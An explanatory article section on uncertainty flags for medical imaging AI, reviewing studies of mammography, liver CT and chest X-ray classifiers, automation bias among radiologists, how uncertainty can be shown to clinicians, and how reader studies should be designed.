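A small clinic would struggle to fit a learned rule. It would need both the true diagnosis and a doctor's recorded decision for each labelled image, and enough images in each range of scores to compare the classifier's accuracy with the doctors'. If only 20 of the clinic's 200 calibration patients have scores between 0.4 and 0.5, the classifier might diagnose 14 correctly and the doctors 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

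### Dutch mammograms that no radiologist would read

In *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (*Radiology*, August 2025), Verboom, Kroes and colleagues tested a complete reading strategy on stored exams from the Dutch screening programme, in which two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The data covered 41,469 exams of 15,522 women in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, according to *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from RSNA, which publishes the journal. Screening had found 332 cancers, and another 34 were found between screening rounds.

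The AI system gave each exam a malignancy score from 1 to 100 and an uncertainty score. If the uncertainty score was above its threshold, two radiologists would read the exam as usual. Otherwise the decision to recall the woman for more tests would depend on the malignancy score alone.

Verboom and colleagues divided the women into two equal groups, set both thresholds on one group and tested them on the other. According to *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, they looked for thresholds that sent as few exams as possible to radiologists while finding at least as many cancers as double reading and recalling no more women.

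The researchers tried eight uncertainty measures. Some came from Monte Carlo dropout and others directly from the network's probability, and each used either the most suspicious region of the mammogram or all the regions. Only three let the AI take over some exams while meeting both conditions. The best was the entropy of the average probability for the most suspicious region.

| | Double reading | AI with flags | AI alone |
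| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exams that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% | 0% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 exams | 23.9 | 23.7 | 52.8 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 exams | 6.7 | 6.6 | About the same |

The hybrid strategy would have cut the number of exams radiologists read by 38%, with almost no change in recalls or cancers detected. The 95% interval for cancer detection was 5.5 to 7.7 per 1,000 with either strategy, according to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading*.

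A rough calculation suggests that the flags stopped many more false alarms than random referral would have. Working alone, the AI would have recalled about 46 women without cancer per 1,000 exams. Referring a random 61.9% of exams to radiologists would have left about 18 of these recalls to the AI. In the tested strategy, the AI recalled only about 4.5 women per 1,000 without a radiologist, including some who did have cancer. The standalone AI and the tested strategy may have used different thresholds for the malignancy score, so the flags might not explain all of the difference. The AI also separated cancers from normal exams better when its predictions were certain (AUROC 0.96) than when they were uncertain (0.87).

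Verboom and colleagues also tried ignoring uncertainty and sending radiologists only the exams with the highest malignancy scores. Radiologists would then have had to read 91.1% of exams to keep detection and recall at the level of double reading. The flags may do better than this simpler rule partly because the AI can then recall women as well as clear them. A detection is lost whenever the AI clears a cancer that radiologists would have found, but an AI that also recalls women can make up for this by finding cancers that the radiologists missed. The advantage may not come from extra information, since the best uncertainty measure is itself calculated from the network's probability for one region.

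The AI confidently cleared one woman's exam, although screening had found cancer. She was 52 and had ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The first radiologist saw nothing suspicious on her mammogram, the second did, and the programme recalled her after arbitration. The AI gave her exam a malignancy score of 30 and an uncertainty score of 0.57 out of 1. That uncertainty score corresponds to a malignancy probability of about 13% for the suspicious region. RSNA also shows two cancers with malignancy scores of 40 and 44 that the AI would have missed on its own. Their uncertainty scores were 0.86 and 0.98, so both exams would have gone to radiologists.

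One missed cancer is too little evidence to judge how safe the AI is on exams where it was confident. On those exams, its sensitivity was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for the two radiologists, and the difference was not statistically significant. The test group had only about 77 cancers among these exams, so the 95% interval for the AI's sensitivity extends roughly 8 points either way, and its true sensitivity could be several points below the radiologists'.

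The AI would have made 19% of the recalls without any radiologist seeing the mammogram. Verboom noted that most women want at least one radiologist to read theirs, and suggested that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls. This would add only about 4.5 exams per 1,000 and raise the share that radiologists read from 61.9% to about 62.4%.

The study was retrospective, so no woman's care depended on the flags. It also didn't measure reading time, and reading 38% fewer exams may save less than 38% of the time if uncertain exams take longer to read. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to have uncertain exams. Verboom told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the AI was uncertain about, which are the exams referred to them.

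All the exams came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the numbers probably won't carry over directly to countries such as the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The numbers are even less applicable to systems built with few labels, because the network was not trained on a small dataset and setting the thresholds alone took about 20,700 exams with known outcomes.

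### Liver scans and chest X-rays

Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multicentre Detection and Classification of Colorectal Liver Metastases on CT*, fine-tuned a medical foundation model to recognise bowel cancer that had spread to the liver. A clinic with few labels might also start from such a model, but the team fine-tuned theirs on 1,704 patients. They trained five versions of the network on different parts of the data and used the variance of the five probabilities as the uncertainty score.

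Mali and colleagues tested an averaged prediction on 930 patients from four European hospitals and a public collection, and it was wrong for 163 of them (17.5%). Setting aside the 20% of patients with the most uncertain predictions raised balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, from 0.83 to 0.86. If the error rate among the remaining patients was about 14%, the flags caught roughly 36% of the errors, compared with 20% for random referral. The researchers set the cut-off by ranking the test patients, so they show the effect of referring 20% of patients, but not whether a hospital could achieve that rate with a threshold chosen beforehand.

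For the 186 patients set aside, the network's balanced accuracy was 0.51, about the same as guessing, but its AUROC was 0.74. The 95% interval for the balanced accuracy was only 0.50 to 0.53, which suggests that the network gave almost all of these patients the same diagnosis. That diagnosis would have been right for many of them.

The network's probabilities also needed correction. Mali and colleagues describe them as slightly overconfident, but their calibration slope of 3.4 indicates underconfidence. With that slope and their intercept of 0.15, patients with a predicted risk of 60% would have a true risk of about 82%.

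*AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in *Scientific Reports* in which a chest X-ray classifier could abstain separately on each of four conditions. It abstained when the entropy of its prediction exceeded a calibrated threshold. When it answered 70% of the time, the balanced error rate (1 minus balanced accuracy) fell by 25% to 36%, depending on the condition. If balanced error behaves like an ordinary error rate, the 30% of predictions flagged for referral contained 48% to 55% of the errors. The researchers also reported improvements when they trained on one of three X-ray collections and tested on another.

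Referring 30% of predictions to a radiologist can mean referring more than 30% of X-rays, because the classifier makes a prediction for each of four conditions. If it abstained independently on each condition, 76% of X-rays would have at least one prediction for a radiologist to review. The true share is probably lower, because an unclear image tends to be unclear for several conditions at once. To plan staffing, a hospital needs to know how many X-rays will be referred, not just how many predictions.

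The table compares the studies that give enough information to estimate the share of errors caught.

| Study and cases | Share referred | Share of errors caught | Compared with random referral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leibig and colleagues, retinal photographs | 20% | About 38% | 1.9 times |
| Olsson and colleagues, ordinary prostate biopsies | 22% | 93% | 4.2 times |
| Olsson and colleagues, atypical prostate biopsies | 80% | 93% | 1.2 times |
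| Dolezal and colleagues, adenocarcinomas outside the lung | 41% | About 88% | 2.2 times |
| Mali and colleagues, liver scans | 20% | About 36% | 1.8 times |
| Yesil's chest X-ray study | 30% of findings | About 48–55% | 1.6–1.8 times |

The last column is not a fair ranking of the methods, because the highest possible score depends on the share of cases referred. A policy that refers 80% of cases would catch about 80% of errors by chance, so even if it catches every error, it does only 1.25 times as well as chance.

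Some classifiers also make too many errors for a modest number of flags to catch. With two possible diagnoses, a sensible classifier is wrong on at most half of any large group it flags, because otherwise the developer could improve it by reversing its answers for that group. Flagging 20 liver patients in 100 can therefore catch at most about 10 errors. The liver network made 17.5 errors per 100 patients, so even an ideal score would have caught only about 57% of them. The prostate system made fewer than 2 errors per 100 biopsies and flagged 22, so this limit did not prevent it from catching them all. A clinic whose classifier is often wrong can expect to refer many patients or miss many errors, however good its uncertainty score.

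### Small training sets and prospective tests

Dolezal and colleagues repeated their lung cancer experiment with smaller training sets to test whether flags still work when slides are scarce. In cross-validation, confident predictions had a higher AUROC than a standard network's predictions with as few as 100 training slides. On the outside collection, the benefit was clearest with 200 or more.

Flags still helped with 200 to 400 slides when one cancer was three times as common as the other, but at ten times as common, confident predictions were no better than a standard network's. A likely reason is that 200 slides at that ratio include only about 18 of the rarer cancer, which leaves very few errors for learning a threshold.

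The clinic in the running example has 120 diseased and 480 healthy training patients, a ratio of 1 to 4, so it falls between the two conditions. In a screening programme where 4% of people have the disease, the ratio is 1 to 24, which is more extreme than any in this experiment. Such a programme could add diseased patients from other sources to its training set, but its calibration and test patients would still need to match the people it screens.

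All the flag results in the table, as well as the mammography result, come from stored images. Verboom told Allegretto that the team is planning a prospective study. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study of a related rule, which clears mammograms with a low cancer risk and doesn't use a separate uncertainty score. Radiologists in that study read only about a third of the exams. Cancer detection rose by 15% and recalls by nearly 15%.

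Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a similar rule that Norwegian researchers tested on 30,724 stored exams. The rule could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Both studies suggest that radiologists may not need to read every mammogram, but neither tests whether an uncertainty score would have flagged the cancers that were missed because their risk scores were low.

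## How clinicians respond when uncertainty is shown

Most studies on stored images count an error as caught once the case is flagged for a doctor to review. In a clinic, the doctor still has to reach the right diagnosis. The doctor may accept the classifier's answer despite the flag, or may also find the flagged images hard to diagnose. Flags can also do harm if doctors trust unflagged answers too much, because some of those answers are wrong despite their low estimated uncertainty.

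In the running example, the classifier is wrong about 17 of the 50 flagged patients and 3 of the 150 others. Suppose a doctor sees the classifier's answer for each flagged patient, accepts a share $a$ of the wrong answers and overturns a share $o$ of the right ones. With two possible diagnoses, and nobody reading the unflagged images, the final number of errors is

$$3 + 17a + 33o$$

| Doctor's reading of the flagged patients | $a$ | $o$ | Final errors |
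| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Accepts every answer | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong about a fifth, whatever the classifier answered | 0.20 | 0.20 | 13 |
| Leans on the classifier | 0.40 | 0.10 | 13 |
| Wrong about a third, whatever the classifier answered | 0.34 | 0.34 | 20 |

If a doctor is wrong about a third of the flagged patients, they do no better on them than the classifier, so the clinic pays for 50 readings and still makes 20 errors. Images that are hard for the software also seem to be hard for doctors, as they were for radiologists in the Dutch mammogram study.

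### Four ways to present an uncertain case

A clinic can show the doctor a percentage, sort cases into zones, list the plausible diagnoses, or withhold the classifier's answer. The table shows what a doctor would see for two patients, one with a 3% predicted probability of disease and one with 45%.

| Presentation | Patient at 3% | Patient at 45% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage | "Disease: 3%" | "Disease: 45%" |
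| Three zones | "Reliable negative" | "Uncertain, rely on your own reading" |
| Prediction set | "No disease" | "Disease or no disease" |
| Silent routing | No doctor reads the image | The image, without the classifier's answer or score |

When there are two possible diagnoses, a prediction set gives the doctor about the same information as three zones. The two differ more when there are many possible diagnoses, because a set can, for example, narrow seven skin conditions to two. Verboom and colleagues used silent routing for uncertain mammograms.

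### Confident wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. In an experiment it describes, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. These gaps include both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones, so they overstate how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy compared with working unaided.

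Taib, Chen and colleagues compared mammogram reading with and without AI in a July 2026 *Radiology* study. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and read them again six weeks later with a commercial tool. The tool marked every region it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. In the 14 cases where the tool missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about 10 cancers detected to between 5 and 6.

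Eye-tracking cameras recorded slightly fewer fixations on the missed cancers, 0.44 per second compared with 0.47. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers suggest readers searched less when the tool failed to mark the right area. The tool's marks also took time to check. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more.

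The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone in the second round, which would explain part of the fall in sensitivity. On 14 normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. It would have fallen if they had simply followed the marks. Every reader worked without AI first, so the study can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the order. It also used one company's software, and the readers had little experience with AI.

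Even so, a fall of 32 points is a problem for any clinic that relies on doctors to catch confident errors, because a doctor who checks a case with the classifier's answer on the screen is not an independent second reader. An uncertainty flag can't help with these errors, because their uncertainty scores are low. Suppose the three unflagged errors in the running example are all missed disease, and a doctor looks over the unflagged images. At the rates in the mammogram study, the doctor would find about two of the three without seeing the classifier's answer and about one after seeing "healthy". Those 14 cancers may have been unusually hard to see, so the exact numbers won't carry over.

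Other studies have found weaker effects. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong AI advice in about a third of cases.

### How radiologists use a percentage

In the largest of these experiments with radiologists, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 participants to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. Depending on the experimental condition, the radiologists also saw the AI's probability for each disease as a percentage, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The main analysis covers two broad radiological findings, and the researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists.

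The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its probabilities moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. Access to the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, but seeing the AI's probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average. The probabilities helped when they were close to zero, meaning that the AI was confident that disease was absent. When they were in the middle of the range, radiologists made more wrong decisions than they did without AI.

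The researchers explain this with a model of how radiologists combine the AI's probability with their own. If the AI is calibrated and a share $\pi$ of patients have the disease, their best-fitting version is

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{final}}}{1-p_{\text{final}}} = 0.88\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{own}}}{1-p_{\text{own}}} + 0.26\left(\ln\frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{1-p_{\text{AI}}} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

The weight of 0.26 means that radiologists give the AI much less influence than their own reading. They also treat its probability as independent evidence, although it comes from the same X-ray they read. Suppose 10% of patients have the disease. A radiologist notices a faint shadow, judges it harmless and estimates a 10% risk. The AI then gives 40% because of the same shadow. The formula raises the radiologist's estimate to 19%, and most of the increase comes from the AI. The radiologist had already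 taken the shadow into account, so the correct change might be close to zero.

A probability of 40% is a poor way to tell a doctor that the classifier is unsure, because it is also four times the usual risk and a doctor can easily read it as evidence of disease. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although using the information correctly would have lowered them.

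These radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which is compatible with the finding that others readily followed wrong advice. Anyone who gives the AI any weight will do worse on the cases it gets wrong, so a drop in accuracy on those cases doesn't prove that the reader trusts it too much overall. The tasks also differ, since a mark on a mammogram directs where a reader looks, unlike a probability for a whole chest X-ray.

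More instruction may not solve the problem, because the radiologists had already read about the AI's accuracy, seen 50 examples of its output and answered questions about it before they started. Bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues cite a more hopeful 2026 study by Martin, in which people with a better sense of their own accuracy gained more from AI.

### Scores and explanations

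The percentages in that experiment were probabilities of disease. A clinic could instead show a separate uncertainty score next to the diagnosis. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* with five medical experts and nine images of blood cells. Each expert saw each image with its predicted cell type and uncertainty score, then rated how much they agreed with the prediction. Six of the nine predictions were wrong, and the experts agreed with them in 12 of 30 responses (40%).

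Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent overreliance. But the 40% acceptance rate is hard to interpret because three of the six wrong predictions had a low uncertainty score, and an expert who accepted one of those was using the score as intended. The paper doesn't report how many of the 12 acceptances involved high scores, so experts may have accepted the prediction in anywhere from none to 12 of the 15 cases where an expert saw a wrong prediction with a high score. The study also had no condition without scores, so it can't show whether the scores affected the experts' decisions.

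The experts then saw an explanation of the uncertainty, which highlighted parts of the cell. To produce it, a second network tries to redraw the image from the features that the classifier uses. If $x_j$ is the true brightness of pixel $j$, $\hat{x}_j$ is the redrawn one and $w_j$ is the pixel's share of influence on the prediction, the uncertainty score is

$$u = \sum_j w_j\,|x_j - \hat{x}_j|$$

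The display highlights the pixels that contribute most to the score, which are those that influence the prediction but come out badly in the redrawn image. In one example, it marked the unusual shape of a cell's nucleus. The explanations tended to raise the experts' confidence in correct predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high scores. For wrong predictions with low scores the effect was mixed, and in four responses the expert became more confident in a wrong answer. Those experts said the highlighted areas matched their own doubts about the cell. Such a match can apparently make a wrong answer more convincing.

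Another experiment also suggests caution about explanations. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy fell to 61.7% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI, and to 63.9% when the predictions came with explanations. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Zones and prediction sets

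The most favourable result for showing uncertainty to doctors comes from a three-zone display for screening mammograms, which Kim, Bahl and colleagues presented at the 2026 RSNA radiology meeting. The display separates reliable positive predictions, reliable negative predictions and uncertain ones. For the uncertain ones, the software suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment. The figures below come from Hall (2026), *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*.

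| | Unassisted | Standard AI | Three zones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% (93% in the article's summary) |
| Share of negative readings that were right | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

The other figures fit a sensitivity of 95% slightly better than 93%. If half of the women had cancer and specificity was 76% throughout, about 66% of unassisted readers' negative readings would be correct, as reported. With three zones, 94% of negative readings would be correct if sensitivity was 95%, and 92% if it was 93%.

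The same calculation implies that around half of the women in this test had cancer. In ordinary screening fewer than 1% do, so over 99% of negative readings would be right even if radiologists missed a third of the cancers. Radiologists may behave differently when they expect cancer in half the cases.

Hall does not report how many readers or mammograms the study included, so it is impossible to tell how precise these results are. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in specificity, in the share of positive readings that were correct, or in AUROC. In a small study, however, an important change in specificity could fail to reach significance. A gain of more than 20 points in sensitivity over standard AI, at the same specificity, would normally raise the AUROC too. Bahl said that larger reader studies and tests in other screening populations are needed.

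The result doesn't contradict the study of 60 mammograms. Readers who find about 95% of cancers can't have missed many in the "reliable negative" zone, either because the software put few cancers there or because readers overruled it. In the 60-mammogram study, the tool had missed 14 of 40 cancers. A "reliable negative" label on a missed cancer could be more misleading than a missing mark, and these results are little evidence of how often radiologists would overrule such a label.

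The main evidence on prediction sets comes from members of the public. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a randomized trial with 450 people. The three tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in an online comment, and the type of thing a word refers to. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal prediction set. The lists of three and the prediction sets contained the right answer about equally often.

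People given prediction sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people given lists of three answers. On the emotion task, they got 59% right, compared with 55%. The sets were shorter on average than the lists, and their length indicated the model's uncertainty. Most of the benefit came from sets with only one answer. When the researchers lengthened the emotion sets from an average of 2.5 answers to 2.8, accuracy fell to 57%. Prediction sets did not consistently make people faster.

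Two results are reasons not to assume that prediction sets will help doctors with flagged cases. People working without help also did worse on the items where the model's sets were long, so they were least able to help where the model was most uncertain. And on two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was right more often than the answers of people who had seen its sets. On the emotion task, the model's top answer was right 67% of the time.

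The trial also didn't compare a prediction set with a single answer plus a calibrated probability, the choice many clinics would face. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that the best way to use a set is not well defined. Suppose a dermatologist would remove any lesion with more than a 10% chance of melanoma. A set of "melanoma or mole" is consistent with a melanoma chance of 5% or 80%, so the dermatologist couldn't decide from the set alone but could from a calibrated probability. Sets are probably most useful when there are many possible diagnoses and the doctor might not have thought of the right one.

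### Showing uncertainty or hiding the answer

Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out who should read each case, given the AI's probability and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who had not seen the AI's answer. Having a radiologist use the AI's answer was rarely best, though this would change if radiologists correctly combined it with their own reading. Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have called for a "division of labor" between AI and radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI*.

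The argument for hiding the classifier's answer is fairly strong for flagged cases, because these are the cases where the answer is least reliable and where probabilities made radiologists perform worse. The main argument against hiding it is that the classifier is still right about 33 of the 50 flagged patients in the running example. If seeing the answer makes doctors accept 40% of the wrong answers instead of 20%, they make 3.4 more errors. Showing the answer then reduces total errors only if doctors also overturn fewer than about 10% of the right answers, down from 20%. If the extra errors are missed disease, they would need to overturn even fewer for showing the answer to be worthwhile.

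A doctor could also read the image first and ask for the classifier's answer only when in doubt. The chest X-ray experiment gives this some support, because AI helped radiologists who were unsure on their own. The experiment doesn't show what happens when both are unsure, which will often be the case after a flag. Gommers told RSNA, in *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, that her team is testing whether AI information should appear immediately or on request. The team is also developing ways to predict when the AI is uncertain, so that radiologists see its advice only when it is likely to help.

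Silent routing has a serious drawback for unflagged cases, because no doctor sees the classifier's confident errors. Suppose again that all three unflagged errors are missed disease, and that a doctor reading without AI would find two of them. The doctor would also read the 147 images that the classifier got right, and would add about seven errors by overturning 5% of them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm. If it is 20 times worse, the clinic should have a doctor read these images without seeing the classifier's answer.

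### What a reader study has to measure

A study comparing these options needs at least three conditions for the same kinds of cases: reading without AI, reading with the AI's answer and its uncertainty, and silent routing. It should report how often doctors accept wrong answers and overturn right ones, separately for flagged and unflagged cases. These rates are the most important result, and an overall accuracy figure would hide them, as the chest X-ray experiment shows. The study also needs to record reading time and count errors across the whole system, including those in cases that no doctor reads.

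Studies should randomize the order in which clinicians see the conditions. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* tested a display of the AI's certainty, but only together with a heatmap and always after the other kinds of help. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore can't isolate the display's effect. Agarwal and colleagues varied the order in one of their designs, in which each radiologist read every patient in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart.

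Choosing the cases is harder. Confident errors are rare, so a study with a normal mix of patients might contain only two or three. A study can add more of them to measure how doctors respond, then weight the results by how often such errors occur in the clinic. But readers who see a wrong answer in every fourth case may become more suspicious of the AI than they would be at work. Silent routing also changes the mix, because disease is more common in the cases left for readers. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* notes that readers call more images abnormal when disease is more common, and recommends testing readers at several thresholds for removing low-risk mammograms.

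Such a study also needs about 80 independent responses to wrong answers in each condition to distinguish an acceptance rate of 40% from one of 20% with reasonable reliability. Five doctors reading the clinic's 17 flagged errors would give 85 responses, but these would not be independent, because all five would be looking at the same images.

A small clinic can start with a simpler method, in which the doctor records a diagnosis for each flagged patient before seeing the classifier's answer, then records whether the answer changed it. Recording the diagnosis first protects it from automation bias. Once the true diagnoses are known, the clinic can see how often the answer helped or misled its doctors. It won't learn how they would have behaved if they had seen the answer first, since a doctor who has already written down a diagnosis may be less willing to change it.
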